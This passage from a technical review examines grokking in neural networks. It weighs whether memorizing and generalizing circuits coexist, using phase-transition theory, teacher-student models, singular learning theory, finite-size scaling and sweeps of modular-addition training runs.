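The memorizing norm rises with the number of examples, so moving down a column corresponds to enlarging the training set. The optimum jumps at one dataset size when κ is above 2 and is a blend at every dataset size when κ is below 2. Neither resembles the mean-field mixture, in which the shares of memorizing and generalizing neurons change between two definite end points. The first rule comes closest to coexistence when κ = 2 and the norms are exactly equal, because every division of the weight then gives the same loss, as with the vessel under a piston at exactly P*. The strength of weight decay, α, appears in neither rule, which is why Varma and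 colleagues predicted that it would not shift the critical dataset size.

Which rule applies to real networks is unclear. Counting layers suggests the jump, since a two-layer ReLU network has κ = 2, and in a network like Rubin and colleagues' modular one, whose neurons square their input, scaling all the weights by c scales the output by c³. Measurements suggest a blend. When Varma and colleagues trained already generalizing networks further on 390 to 1,494 examples, the ratio of generalizing to memorizing logits rose smoothly with dataset size, over six orders of magnitude. At κ = 1.2, the ratio of norms would have to grow a hundredfold to produce that rise while the data grew less than fourfold, which seems far too much. At κ = 1.8, it would have to grow only 2.2-fold. If the measurement is accurate, it fits a κ slightly below 2 and a steep blend.

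A blend of circuits also doesn't produce intermediate accuracy by itself. In the simulation, each circuit is a lookup table. On a test pair, the generalizing table adds w_G to the logit of the right answer, and the memorizing table adds w_M to the logit of a wrong one. The model answers correctly whenever w_G is larger than w_M, so a blend that is 57% generalizing gets every test pair right, and one that is 43% generalizing gets none right. An accuracy of 60% requires the balance to vary across test pairs, and the theorem doesn't include that variation.

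The theorem describes only the lowest point of the loss, which training may not reach. When κ is above q, the penalty on an unused circuit rises infinitely steeply from zero, so a network that only memorizes sits in a local minimum at every dataset size. With κ = 3, the generalizing circuit grows only after its weight passes 1/64 of the memorizing circuit's if the norms are 1 and 2, or 56% if they are 1 and 1.1. Close to the critical dataset size, such a network could keep memorizing indefinitely even though generalizing would give a lower loss.

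### Do the circuits produce identical logits?

The assumption of identical logits does most of the work in the proof, and in modular addition it is false as stated. The trigonometric rule gives answer c the logit

Σₖ cos( 2πk(a + b − c)/p )

summed over a few key frequencies k. With p = 113 and one frequency, the best wrong answer scores cos(2π/113), which is 99.8% of the right answer's score. With five frequencies, the logits of the wrong answers still scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 32% of the right answer's logit. A lookup table like the one in the simulation gives every wrong answer exactly zero.

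When the two circuits produce different logits, the training loss depends on how the weight is divided between them, not just on the total. If their scores for wrong answers are unrelated, their errors partly cancel. With equal contributions, the right answer's logit doubles while the spread of the wrong answers' logits grows only by a factor of about 1.4. The combination can have a lower training loss than either circuit alone at the same total weight, which favours a blend even when κ is above q. How strong this effect is in trained networks is unknown.

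Varma and colleagues did separate the two sets of logits, though not to test this assumption. They counted the part of the output made up of the trigonometric functions as generalizing and the rest as memorizing. In semi-grokked networks, the memorizing part assigned large negative logits to the correct answers on training examples, so the two parts were not identical. They attribute this to the method, since both circuits raise the logits of the same answers on the training set and the trigonometric part therefore probably absorbs some of the memorizing logits. The split therefore overstates generalization and cannot show whether the assumption roughly holds.

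The penalty also assumes that the circuits use separate weights, since only then is it correct to add their penalties. If one neuron serves both circuits, the total penalty is different, and the theorem does not determine whether the neurons would divide into two kinds.

### Hidden units that specialize together or in turn

Physicists have studied single neurons directly since the early 1990s in the teacher–student setting, where a student network learns from the outputs of a fixed teacher network. In the simplest version, the committee machine, both networks have one hidden layer and equal output weights. *Neural networks* (2023), a review of the field, credits Henry Schwarze and John Hertz with extending the analysis in 1993 to machines whose hidden units receive the whole input. Such a machine does no better than a linear model until the number of examples passes a threshold, after which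 each student unit aligns with a different teacher unit. An "unspecialized" unit here overlaps equally with all the teacher's units, whereas in the mean-field theory it fluctuates around zero.

In *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr calculated the equilibrium state of a student network with K hidden units and S-shaped activations, in the limit of strong training noise. They minimized a free energy, which is the generalization error, weighted by the amount of data, minus the entropy of the weights. They described the student by R, each unit's overlap with its own teacher unit, and S, its overlap with each of the other teacher units. The table gives their thresholds in examples per student weight, multiplied by the inverse temperature β.

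| Hidden units K | Specialized state first exists | Specialized state becomes favoured | Unspecialized state stops being stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| 5 | 44.3 | 46.6 | 62.8 |
| Very many | 61.0 | 69.1 | 4πK |

With two units the transition is continuous, and R − S grows from zero like the square root of the distance past the threshold. Just past the threshold, both units are weakly specialized, so the whole network is in a partly specialized phase. With three or more units the transition is first-order. When the number of units K is very large, their equation gives R − S of about 0.75 at the point where the specialized state becomes favoured, so the overlap jumps most of the way to perfect alignment.

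The transition is first-order, but there is no mixed phase. Between 44.3 and 62.8, a five-unit network has two possible states, each a state of the whole network, and their free energies are equal only at 46.6. The lack of a mixed phase follows partly from Biehl and colleagues' assumption that all the units behave alike. Their computer simulations, with 50 inputs and up to four hidden units, supported this assumption.

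Those simulations also show that a histogram of pooled overlaps can mislead. In a specialized network with four units, each unit overlaps strongly with one teacher unit and weakly with the other three. The pooled overlaps between student and teacher therefore form two peaks, and the peak near zero holds three times as many overlaps as the other. A mixture in which only a quarter of the neurons had specialized would be expected to produce the same pattern. To find two kinds of neuron, an experimenter has to check whether each neuron is aligned with anything.

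The unspecialized state can also remain locally stable well after the specialized state becomes better. With 100 hidden units, it stays locally stable until there are about 18 times as many examples as at the point where the specialized state becomes better. A network stuck in the unspecialized state in this range appears to have converged but is not at its optimum.

How a committee specializes depends on its activation function and its teacher. In *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, Afanah and Rosenow (2026) found a continuous transition for ReLU units in the same kind of problem where S-shaped units give a first-order one. Rubin and colleagues' first model also has S-shaped units, so its jump may not carry over to ReLU networks. Wolfgang Kinzel's review *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* describes a committee of three units with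 binary weights learning from a one-unit teacher. At first the three units align equally, and later the committee reaches perfect answers through discontinuous transitions. Because the committee decides by majority, two perfect units are enough, and the third can differ.

### Strong features first

The committee results hold when there are far fewer hidden units than inputs. In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) worked out the case where the number of hidden units grows in proportion to the input dimension d and the number of examples n grows in proportion to d². Their student is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other method can do better on average. It has the teacher's architecture, its prior is the distribution of the teacher's weights, and its predictions average over all weights compatible with the data.

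With few examples, this student is in the "universal phase", where it learns the best quadratic approximation to the teacher without aligning any hidden unit with a teacher unit. It still beats kernel methods, which cannot adapt their features. This is an equilibrium state with middling performance in which all the neurons are unspecialized, so a network can partly generalize without having a mixture of neuron types.

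Above a critical value of n/d², units begin to specialize. They do so in one collective transition if the teacher's output weights are all equal; otherwise the units aligned with the strongest features specialize first and the others follow one after another as the data increase. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) gives an example of the equal case, with ReLU activations and half as many hidden units as inputs. The transition occurs at n/d² ≈ 5.54, which for d = 150 is about 125,000 examples, or 11 per hidden-layer weight. As in the committee machine, each of the two states can remain metastable on the wrong side of the transition.

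Of these theories, the unequal case comes closest to the mean-field mixture. Over a range of dataset sizes, one network at equilibrium contains finite proportions of specialized and unspecialized neurons, which is a mixed phase by a literal reading of the definition. But here the teacher's output weights determine which features the student has learned, whereas in the mean-field mixture a common discrepancy holds two kinds of otherwise identical neuron in balance. An experimenter could tell the cases apart by checking whether the missing features are the weak ones. In modular addition with the complete table, all the nonzero frequencies are equally strong by symmetry, so there is no weak feature to learn later. A random training subset breaks that symmetry somewhat, but whether it does so enough to matter is an open question.

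The theory covers only the end state, not the course of training, and algorithms may not reach the specialized state. Barbier and colleagues tested two samplers, the Adam optimizer, and a message-passing algorithm. For some targets, particularly those with discrete output weights, the algorithms got stuck in unspecialized solutions. The group argues that for many targets the time to specialize grows exponentially with d. A shorter paper, *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the cause may be a gap between what the data determine and what any practical algorithm can find.

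### Whole networks competing for probability

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, works at a larger scale. It compares regions of weight space, where each point is a complete network, by the share of the Bayesian posterior over weights that they hold. A region's free energy F is minus the logarithm of its share before normalization, and with n examples it is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ log n + c

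where L is the loss per example at the region's best point. The learning coefficient λ describes how much room there is around that point. As one tightens the tolerance ε for what counts as nearly optimal, the volume of acceptable weights shrinks roughly as ε^λ. If the data determine all d weights, λ is d/2. If some weights can change without affecting the output, λ is smaller. With few examples the λ term matters most and the posterior concentrates on simple regions. With more examples the loss takes over.

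For two regions A and B with ΔF = F_B − F_A, the share of B is

1 / (1 + e^(ΔF))

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied a tiny network that has to represent six features in two dimensions. In its good solutions, the weight vectors form a regular polygon. Going from a pentagon, which represents five features, to a hexagon lowers the loss by 0.02055 per example and raises λ by 1.5 and c by 2.75. The two solutions have equal free energy at n = 601 examples. When they sampled the posterior, it switched from pentagons to hexagons between 600 and 700 examples.

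The next table uses their numbers for only two regions. The last column shows what would happen in a larger network if every difference were 100 times as large.

| Examples n | Hexagon share | Share with differences 100 times as great |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 14% | effectively zero |
| 590 | 45% | 2 in a billion |
| 600 | 50% | 13% |
| 602 | 50% | 85% |
| 610 | 54% | all but 1 in 10 million |
| 700 | 86% | effectively all |

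In the tiny network the crossing is wide, with the hexagon share rising from 10% to 90% between about 477 and 721 examples. In the larger network, the same rise takes two or three examples. The band would look wider in an actual sweep, since runs with different training sets have different losses and cross at slightly different points.

Each draw from the posterior is one network with one set of weights, so at the crossing, at 601 examples, about half the draws are pentagons and half are hexagons, and no single network is half of each. If trained networks followed the posterior, about half the training runs would produce pentagons and the rest hexagons. No feedback widens the crossing, because the experimenter sets n and one network's weights don't affect another's.

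The theory allows intermediate states if they are regions in their own right. In the polygon network, the formula predicts that the pentagon is the favoured state from about 380 examples, where it overtakes a four-sided solution, to 601. Over that range the optimal network is missing one of six features, so it is a single, partly complete phase. The lower end of the range is rough because Chen and colleagues consider the formula less reliable below 400. A mixture of specialized and unspecialized neurons could also be such a region, but someone would have to calculate its loss and learning coefficient to find out.

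Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, apply these ideas to addition modulo p. They propose that the generalizing region has a lower λ than the memorizing region, and so holds more of the posterior when both fit the data. Their formulas do not guarantee this. For a network of K squaring neurons, they put λ between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2 for memorizing, and at K(3p − 1)/2 for a generic generalizing solution. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, as in their main experiment, λ is between 2,783 and 27,136 for memorizing and 80,896 for generalizing. The generalizing solution is certain to have the lower λ only if it uses at most 35 distinct neurons, and it cannot have the lower λ if it uses more than 343.

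Cullen and colleagues' experiments fit the proposal better. Over 100 seeds, the estimated λ rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs climbed. But the final estimate grew in proportion to width, which they take as evidence that a wide network is not just a small solution with redundant neurons added. That makes a solution with 35 effective neurons hard to believe at a width of 1,024. If the differences in λ do run into the thousands, the crossing is narrow. With equal training losses and a difference of 1,000, a region's share goes from 10% to 90% when n changes by 0.4%, or about nine examples in 2,000.

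*Programs as Singularities* (2025) cautions that the lower-order terms in the same formula can matter at realistic sample sizes. All of this also concerns the posterior, and gradient descent may behave differently. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a collection of open problems for mathematicians, lists as a central problem whether the theory's geometry also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. The polygon network gives a reason to doubt that it does. Sampling the posterior clearly shows the change from pentagon to hexagon, but Chen, Lau and colleagues never saw it during ordinary training. They suggest that it may be possible but too unlikely at each step to observe.

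## Simulations at equilibrium and scaling with network size

The mean-field theory predicts a mixture for infinitely large networks at equilibrium. Rubin and colleagues compared this prediction with trained networks only for the cubic teacher, the target that depends on one hidden direction of the input. They trained the networks with the noisy gradient descent that the theory assumes. If the theory is right and training has reached equilibrium, a histogram of the trained weights should follow the calculated action.

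### Cubic-teacher networks at five noise levels

The base network had N = 700 neurons, d = 150 inputs and n = 3,000 training examples. Rubin and colleagues drew 50 random training sets and trained at least four networks on each for 360,000 passes through the data, giving about 200 networks at each noise level σ² of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. As the noise falls over this range, the effective interaction u rises from 11 to 98, passing the predicted threshold of 30.2 at σ² = 0.18.

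They then repeated the runs at an eighth, half and twice the base size. The width and the number of examples scale with a factor β, the number of inputs with √β, and the variance of the output weights with 1/√β. At each noise level, this scaling changes only the factor d in front of the action, while u and everything else in the action stay the same.

They measured the overlap Φ between each neuron's input weights and the teacher's direction. The negative logarithm of the histogram of Φ estimates the action directly. The histogram includes 140,000 neurons from 200 base-size networks, so it can show states as rare as about one in 100,000.

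At noise levels above the transition, the measured curves approached the theoretical ones as the networks grew, and they matched at increasingly rare overlaps. The average output also behaved roughly as predicted. Networks learned most of the linear part of the target early, while the cubic part stayed close to zero until σ² fell to about 0.18 and then began to grow, with a sharper bend in larger networks.

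Close to the transition, the measured cubic piece drifted away from the prediction. Rubin and colleagues attribute this to finite size and note that the error looks large because the piece is small there. The simulations therefore support the theory best where all the neurons are unspecialized, and less well in the range where it predicts a mixture. The noise levels are also too widely spaced to locate the transition more precisely than between 0.15 and 0.20. Rubin and colleagues don't report how the share of specialized neurons changes with noise, so the runs don't test the lever rule.

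### What a pooled histogram can show

Each histogram pools neurons from all the networks, so 30% of neurons near the teacher's direction could mean that 30% of the neurons in every network are specialized or that all the neurons are specialized in 30% of the networks. The average output does not distinguish the two cases if the cubic piece grows in proportion to the specialized share.

The error bars could have shown whether each network mixes specialized and unspecialized neurons or whole networks are one or the other. Rubin and colleagues divided the 200 networks into five subsets, made a histogram for each and used the spread between subsets as the error. A subset of 40 base-size networks has 28,000 neurons. The specialized share should vary between subsets by about 0.3 percentage points if each neuron is specialized independently with probability 30%, but by about 7 points if whole networks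 are either specialized or not. Rubin and colleagues do not compare the measured spread with these values. A histogram for each network would be simpler, since 700 neurons are enough to measure a 30% share to within about 2 points.

In the theory, feedback through the discrepancy favours a mixture in every network. The simulations were meant to test this feedback, so the histogram can't count as independent evidence for it.

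### Delayed generalization with 600 examples

The equations leave out the difference between training and test data, so Rubin and colleagues ran a separate experiment where the difference was large. They kept d = 150 but used only 600 examples and a teacher whose cubic term was four times as strong (ε = −1.2 instead of −0.3). They trained 50 networks at each of three widths, 2,800, 1,400 and 700, for 7 million passes at a noise level of 0.05.

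The simulations vary the network's width because noise would not have worked as a control. Very low noise returns the network to the limit where the gap between training and test data disappears, and at high noise the network fails on both. Narrowing the network raises u, here from about 3.8 to 7.5 to 15. These values are below the threshold of 30.2, but a stronger cubic term lowers that threshold.

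At width 2,800 the estimated action had a single minimum, at zero overlap. At width 1,400 two new local minima appeared away from zero, and at width 700 they were deeper. The width-700 networks also grokked, with test loss that stayed flat or rose slightly for a long time and then dropped sharply. In the narrower networks, the cubic part of the output kept growing on test data after it had leveled off on training data.

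These runs link the second minimum to delayed generalization, but they are weaker evidence for a stable mixture. Rubin and colleagues plot each network's loss separately, but they again pool the overlaps across networks. They also don't report that the narrow networks' test performance had stopped improving after 7 million passes, so the final histogram may show neurons that were still switching.

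### Modular addition and the claim of hysteresis

Rubin and colleagues report no trained networks for modular addition. Their results under the heading "Modular algebra numerical simulations" are numerical solutions of the equation for the discrepancy.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe the work of Rubin and colleagues as a study of a teacher–student network trained on modular addition, and as "demonstrating hysteresis and mixed phases". The teacher–student networks learned the cubic function, not modular addition. Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on how it reached its present conditions, as when a magnet stays magnetized after the field is removed. To demonstrate it, an experimenter would have to lower the noise past the transition, raise it again and find a different curve on the way back. Rubin and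 colleagues report no such experiment, and their theory cannot describe hysteresis, because the equilibrium distribution doesn't depend on history.

### Why size matters

A steep curve at one size is weak evidence for a phase transition, because a smooth change can also be steep. Stronger evidence is that the curve keeps getting steeper and the fluctuations keep growing as the system grows. Finite-size scaling is the method of measuring and extrapolating these trends.

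The method needs a size variable that enlarges the system without changing its conditions, such as the number of particles in a fluid at fixed temperature and pressure. Width alone does not qualify in the cubic model, because halving N doubles u. The three widths in the 600-example experiment are three sets of conditions, like three temperatures. The joint scaling by β is a valid size variable because it keeps u fixed.

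Once a size variable is defined, one can look for coexistence in the distribution of the order parameter. At a first-order transition the distribution has two peaks, and the trough between them deepens as the system grows. In *Structural Chirality from Short-Range Order in Heteroanionic Materials* (2026), the natural logarithm of the peak-to-trough ratio rose from 0.28 to 17.75 as the linear size L of a simulated crystal grew from 6 to 18. The probability at the trough was about a quarter lower than at the peaks in the smallest crystal, and more than seven orders of magnitude lower in the largest.

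Two peaks at one size are not enough. In some cases that *Equivalent-neighbor k-core percolation in two dimensions* (2026) examines, small systems have two peaks that merge into one as the system grows, which is the behaviour of a continuous transition. (The model prunes every site with too few connected neighbours until no more can go.)

The table shows this test applied to the cubic-teacher networks. The trough depths are calculated by hand from the formula for the action at the transition. The barrier between the minima there is about 0.010d.

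| Scale β | Neurons N | Inputs d | Examples n | Trough depth (log ratio) | Trough as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 88 | 53 | 375 | 0.5 | 59% |
| 1/2 | 350 | 106 | 1,500 | 1.1 | 35% |
| 1 | 700 | 150 | 3,000 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 2 | 1,400 | 212 | 6,000 | 2.1 | 12% |

Even the largest networks are comparable to the small crystals, so their two groups of neurons would overlap and intermediate neurons would be common. A trough 10 units deep would need d = 1,000, which under the joint scaling means about 31,000 neurons and 133,000 examples. One advantage of the shallow trough is that long training runs should reach equilibrium in this model, unlike in the modular example, because a barrier of 1.5 units hardly slows a neuron down. The low barrier also means that there should be very little hysteresis at these sizes, and that individual neurons probably switch back and forth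 during training, so "specialized" describes a neuron's present state and not a permanent type.

### Fluctuations and the Binder cumulant

When an experimenter has one number per system instead of a histogram of its parts, two further statistics help. One is the susceptibility, which physicists define as the variance of the order parameter multiplied by the number of particles. If a share w of the samples sits at m₂ and the rest at m₁, the variance is w(1 − w)(m₂ − m₁)². This does not shrink as the system grows, so the susceptibility grows in proportion to size. *Macro-level reinforcement tunes the transition order of reversible social contagion* (2026) uses roughly linear growth as evidence of a first-order transition. At a continuous transition, the peak susceptibility usually grows as a different power of the size.

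The other statistic is the Binder cumulant:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

The averages run over many samples of the same system. If m is Gaussian around zero, U is 0, and if m has the same nonzero value in every sample, U is 2/3. At a continuous transition, the curves of U for different sizes cross at nearly the same setting, which locates the transition. At a first-order transition, U dips below zero when a minority of samples is in the ordered state. If a share w of the samples has m = 1 and the rest have m = 0, then U = 1 − 1/(3w), which is about −2.3 for w = 10%. The dip deepens as the system grows because the unordered samples cluster more tightly around zero.

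### The modular-addition sweeps of 2026

Bi and colleagues applied both statistics to transformers with two layers and a fixed width of 128. They used the prime p, rather than width or depth, as the size variable, arguing that increasing p enlarges the task within one family without changing the model. A first sweep on addition covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten training fractions from 0.15 to 0.80. A second covered six primes from 149 to 397 and 11 fractions from 0.36 to 0.46. With 50 seeds per setting, they trained 9,800 networks. All the seeds at a given setting shared one training set, so variation between them comes only from initialization and optimization.

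They split the variance of the network's internal activity on held-out pairs among independent directions. Their order parameter is the logarithm of the ratio of the variance in the top five directions to the variance in all the others. It is zero if the two groups have equal variance and 2.2 if the top five have 90% of the total. They averaged it over the last 1,000 steps to smooth out momentary fluctuations.

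As p grew, the transition steepened, and the Binder curves crossed near a training fraction of 0.39 in the first sweep and 0.418 in the second. The spread of the crossings fell from 0.057 to 0.019, and the crossings did not drift significantly with size. The curves for subtraction and multiplication also crossed, at somewhat larger fractions.

To test for a smooth crossover, Bi and colleagues fitted the peak of the fluctuations with a power law, which grows without limit, and with a curve that levels off. The power law fitted better by the Akaike information criterion, a score for comparing models, with a difference of 11.4 in the first sweep and 16.8 in the second. Differences above 10 usually count as strong evidence. But the second fit rested on six points if it used one peak per prime, and they acknowledge that they compared the power law with only one of many possible crossover curves.

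The paper multiplies the variance by the number of seeds, which is always 50, so the reported growth is in the variance between seeds. If the seeds were split between two fixed states, that variance would level off. Some of the growth may therefore come from the order parameter itself, which can reach higher values at larger primes.

The evidence on the order of the transition was mixed, and they left the question unresolved. Extrapolated to infinite p, the lowest Binder value was 0.001 ± 0.157 in the first sweep, which leans toward a continuous transition, and −0.67 ± 0.11 in the second, which leans toward a first-order one. Since their order parameter is always positive, a negative value requires a long upper tail or a minority of unusually high runs. One run in 50 with five times the value of the others would give about −1. The finding that the seeds form a single cluster at the largest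 primes is based on two tests. The first looked for a gap with similar numbers of runs on both sides, so it would miss a small minority. The second, a smoothed density estimate, found no second peak.

At a fraction of 0.42 and with batches of 512 examples, the fixed budget of 40,000 steps amounts to about 2,200 passes through the training set at p = 149, but only about 310 at p = 397. Some networks below the boundary might have generalized with more training, so the measured boundary may partly separate networks that had enough time to generalize from those that did not.

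The study gives only indirect evidence about coexistence between neurons, because the seeds would form one cluster whether every network held a stable mixture or the transition was continuous. The two cases differ at large size. In a mixed phase, the share of specialized neurons changes gradually over a range that stays wide however large the system becomes. Curves that keep getting steeper are therefore mild evidence against a broad mixed phase. But raising p adds no neurons to a transformer of fixed width, so this sweep does not approach the limit in which the mean-field theory predicts a mixture.

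Chen and colleagues also use p as the size variable in their renormalization study, but they measured the timing of grokking. They trained 350 two-layer networks with 500 neurons on seven moduli and recorded when each network first reached 50% test accuracy. The relative spread of these times between runs shrank as p^(−0.71), so doubling p reduced it by about 39%. After they rescaled time accordingly, the accuracy curves for all seven moduli nearly coincided.

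This scaling form assumes a continuous transition and doesn't test for one. The spread of a plain average over independent contributions would also shrink with p, as p^(−0.5) if their number grows like p and as p^(−1) if it grows like p². Their main set of 30 networks also trained on half of all pairs, and every one reached 99% test accuracy between epochs 170 and 182, so there were no half-generalizing networks to explain. Their order parameter is the sum of the squared weights over all neurons, so it can be the same for a network with two very different groups of neurons as for one whose neurons are all alike.

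### Avalanches in networks of eight sizes

*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) makes a different claim, based on how disturbances in the gradient spread. At each measurement, Wang placed the gradient of every parameter on a random graph. Each component in the largest tenth passed 30% of its value to its neighbours, which could push them past the threshold too. The avalanche size is the number of updates this triggers. Wang fitted the largest avalanche size to N^D, where N is the number of parameters.

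The exponent D was 0.90 ± 0.02 before the networks' accuracy jumped and 1.20 ± 0.02 afterwards. For random gradients, it was 0.99. Doubling the network size therefore multiplied the largest avalanche by about 1.9 before the jump and 2.3 after it. Wang interprets the crossing of D = 1 as a phase transition in the geometry of the gradients.

The networks came in eight sizes, from 81 to 2,001 parameters, with six seeds per size. They learned XOR, which has only four possible inputs. Training and evaluation used the same four, so the jump is sudden learning without delayed generalization. Wang acknowledges this and cites a companion study that found the same crossing in a transformer trained on 80% of the pairs for addition modulo 59. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) describes experiments of this kind.

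Even if the crossing is general, it isn't evidence for or against coexistence. D is fitted across networks of different sizes, so individual networks don't have their own values of D whose distribution could show two peaks. Wang did not test whether the transition is first-order or continuous. The avalanches are also measured over individual parameters, regardless of neuron, so the measurement cannot separate specialized neurons from unspecialized ones.

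## Training runs near the critical dataset size

The most direct evidence about half-generalizing networks comes from sweeps, in which researchers train many networks at different dataset sizes or other settings and compare the trained networks. The strength of this evidence depends on how many runs are near the critical dataset size and whether the researchers report every run or only a summary.

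### The search for semi-grokking

To look for semi-grokking, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, whose complete table has 12,769 pairs. They trained 10 networks with different random seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes, evenly spaced from 1,500 to 2,050 pairs (12% to 16% of the table). Each network had 512 neurons in its hidden layer, and every update used the whole training set.

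At least six of the 200 runs by Varma and colleagues showed clear semi-grokking when training ended. In their example run, test accuracy spiked several times and then settled at 83%, compared with 0.9% for guessing, while training loss kept fluctuating within a fixed range. They do not explain the spikes or the fluctuations. Many other runs stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs (passes through the training set) and then generalized fully, so a shorter experiment would have counted more runs as semi-grokking.

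All 20 sizes are somewhat above their estimate of the critical dataset size, although an even balance between memorizing and generalizing circuits would be expected at the critical size itself. They chose larger sizes for three reasons. The time before a network generalizes rises faster than exponentially as the training set shrinks, and the critical size is well below the smallest size at which anyone had shown grokking, so runs at the critical size might take impossibly long. The seed also changes how efficient each circuit is, so every run has its own critical size. And test accuracy changes sharply with the balance between the circuits, so even a run close to its own critical size will usually end near 0% or 100%. They therefore trained many networks at sizes where most would generalize in a reasonable time, and counted on a few having an unusually inefficient generalizing circuit or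 an unusually efficient memorizing one. Such a run has a higher critical size than the others, which may happen to match the size of its training set.

The six runs are therefore exceptions by design, and 3% is not an estimate of how common semi-grokking is at the typical critical size. The count allows a rough calculation that Varma and colleagues do not make. Suppose a run ends at middling accuracy only if its training set size falls within some window around its own critical size. The sweep has ten runs at each size, and neighbouring sizes are 29 examples apart, so there is one run for every 2.9 examples. If the critical sizes of all possible runs lay inside the sweep, six runs with middling accuracy would imply a window about 17 examples wide. If only a fifth of them lay inside it, the window would be about 87 examples wide. The second figure is more realistic because the sweep lies above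 the typical critical size, but both depend on only six runs.

The theory allows semi-grokking but does not require it, because when two circuits are equally efficient, the optimum may be a blend of both or just one of them (Varma et al., Theorem D.4). A sweep in which no run ended at intermediate test accuracy would therefore also have been compatible with the theory. Varma and colleagues list semi-grokking among their confirmed predictions but acknowledge that the theory does not strictly imply it. Finding it supports circuit efficiency less strongly than their measurements of parameter norm do, since those could have contradicted the theory.

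### A band 1,000 examples wide

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, found a much broader region of partial generalization. They trained one-layer transformers on the same task with 2,000 to 4,000 examples, in steps of 200. The hidden size, which is the length of the network's internal vectors, ranged from 32 to 64. For each combination they ran 11 seeds and reported the average final accuracy on unseen pairs.

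Larger networks needed less data, with average accuracy close to perfect from 3,000 examples at a hidden size of 64 and from 4,000 at a hidden size of 32. Just below the dataset size where accuracy became near-perfect, every model had a range about 1,000 examples wide in which average accuracy was intermediate, which Huang and colleagues call semi-grokking. For the largest model, this range ran from 2,000 to 3,000 examples. They place the critical dataset size at the top of the range, so their critical sizes are not directly comparable with those of Varma and colleagues. They also use "ungrokking" differently, for networks that never generalize from a random initialization.

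They explain the band as a combination of memorizing and generalizing circuits within each network. Their figures include one run of this kind, with a hidden size of 32 and 3,000 examples. But the width of the band comes from averages, and averages can be intermediate without any intermediate network. Suppose that every network either generalizes perfectly or is left guessing, and that the dataset size at which it switches varies between runs, with a mean of 2,500 and a standard deviation of 250. The expected results for 11 runs are then:

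| Training examples | Runs at 100% (expected, of 11) | Runs at about 1% | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.3 | 10.7 | 3% |
| 2,200 | 1.3 | 9.7 | 12% |
| 2,400 | 3.8 | 7.2 | 35% |
| 2,600 | 7.2 | 3.8 | 66% |
| 2,800 | 9.7 | 1.3 | 89% |
| 3,000 | 10.7 | 0.3 | 98% |

Average accuracy climbs smoothly over about 1,000 examples and would be 50% at 2,500, but no run scores between 1% and 100%. A 10% variation between runs is enough to produce the whole band. Varma and colleagues' six runs suggest that the transition in a single network spans far fewer than 1,000 examples, so most of the band would come from differences between runs. Their networks were larger, though, so the comparison is loose. They also found that accuracy changed more smoothly with dataset size in networks that had already generalized before training on the smaller set.

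Only intermediate averages are ambiguous, because if an average is close to 0% or 100%, all the runs must be close to it too. In a second sweep, Huang and colleagues trained on 2,600 examples and found an average of zero for hidden sizes from 24 to 40, so none of those networks generalized.

For that second sweep they also drew 95% confidence intervals, which show how much the runs vary around the average. If six of 11 runs score 100% and five score 0%, the average is 55% and the interval extends about 35 percentage points on either side. If all 11 runs score around 55%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, it extends only 7 points on either side. An interval extending 35 points on either side of an intermediate average would mean that the runs are split. However, their discussion of the sweep uses only the averages.

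Plotting the final accuracy of every run would be better still. Two clusters, one near chance and one near 100%, would show that the runs are split, and a single cluster in between would rule that out. With few seeds, though, such a plot can miss intermediate runs. If none of 11 runs has intermediate accuracy, the true share of such runs could still be as high as 24% at 95% confidence. With 50 runs, the limit falls to 6%. If 3% of runs semi-grok, as in the sweep of Varma and colleagues, ten seeds at one dataset size will include no such run about three times in four.

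Researchers could also follow one seed across dataset sizes, keeping the initial weights fixed and adding examples to the same training set. If final test accuracy jumps from near zero to near 100% between two neighbouring sizes, that seed has its own sharp threshold. A gradual rise would mean that individual networks can partly generalize.

### Why runs with the same settings end differently

Runs with identical settings can have different outcomes. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), only 177 of 1,000 baseline runs on one task reached a final test accuracy of at least 95%. On another task, networks grokked consistently from different initial weights. The researchers kept 105 of the 177 runs for detailed study, choosing those with a long plateau followed by one quick rise. This is a sensible way to study the mechanism of a clean transition, but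 it leaves out every run that generalized partially or in several stages.

Varma and colleagues attribute the differences between seeds to circuit efficiency. In modular addition, the key frequencies of the trigonometric rule are typically those that were strongest in the random initial weights. Runs with different seeds therefore tend to build the rule from different frequencies, and some combinations may be more efficient than others. Varma and colleagues offer this as speculation, but their efficiency measurements vary widely between seeds, which is consistent with it. If this explanation is right, each run has a different optimum, and a run that memorizes at 1,700 examples may do so because memorizing is the more efficient solution given the circuits it has found.

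A second explanation is that the memorizing and generalizing solutions both have basins at a given dataset size, where a basin is a region of weight space from which training leads to the same solution. The outcome then depends on which basin the run enters as well as on which solution is better. Two runs with the same optimum can therefore end in different solutions, one of them metastable.

*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) provides evidence for basins from networks with only about 12,000 parameters. For a sixth of the seeds, whether the network generalized depended on the order in which the computer added numbers, which changes results only by rounding errors smaller than the last stored digit. Each pair of runs had the same initial weights and data, so neither explains the different outcomes. The proposed explanation is that the generalizing basin is reachable but so shallow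 that a tiny disturbance determines whether training enters it.

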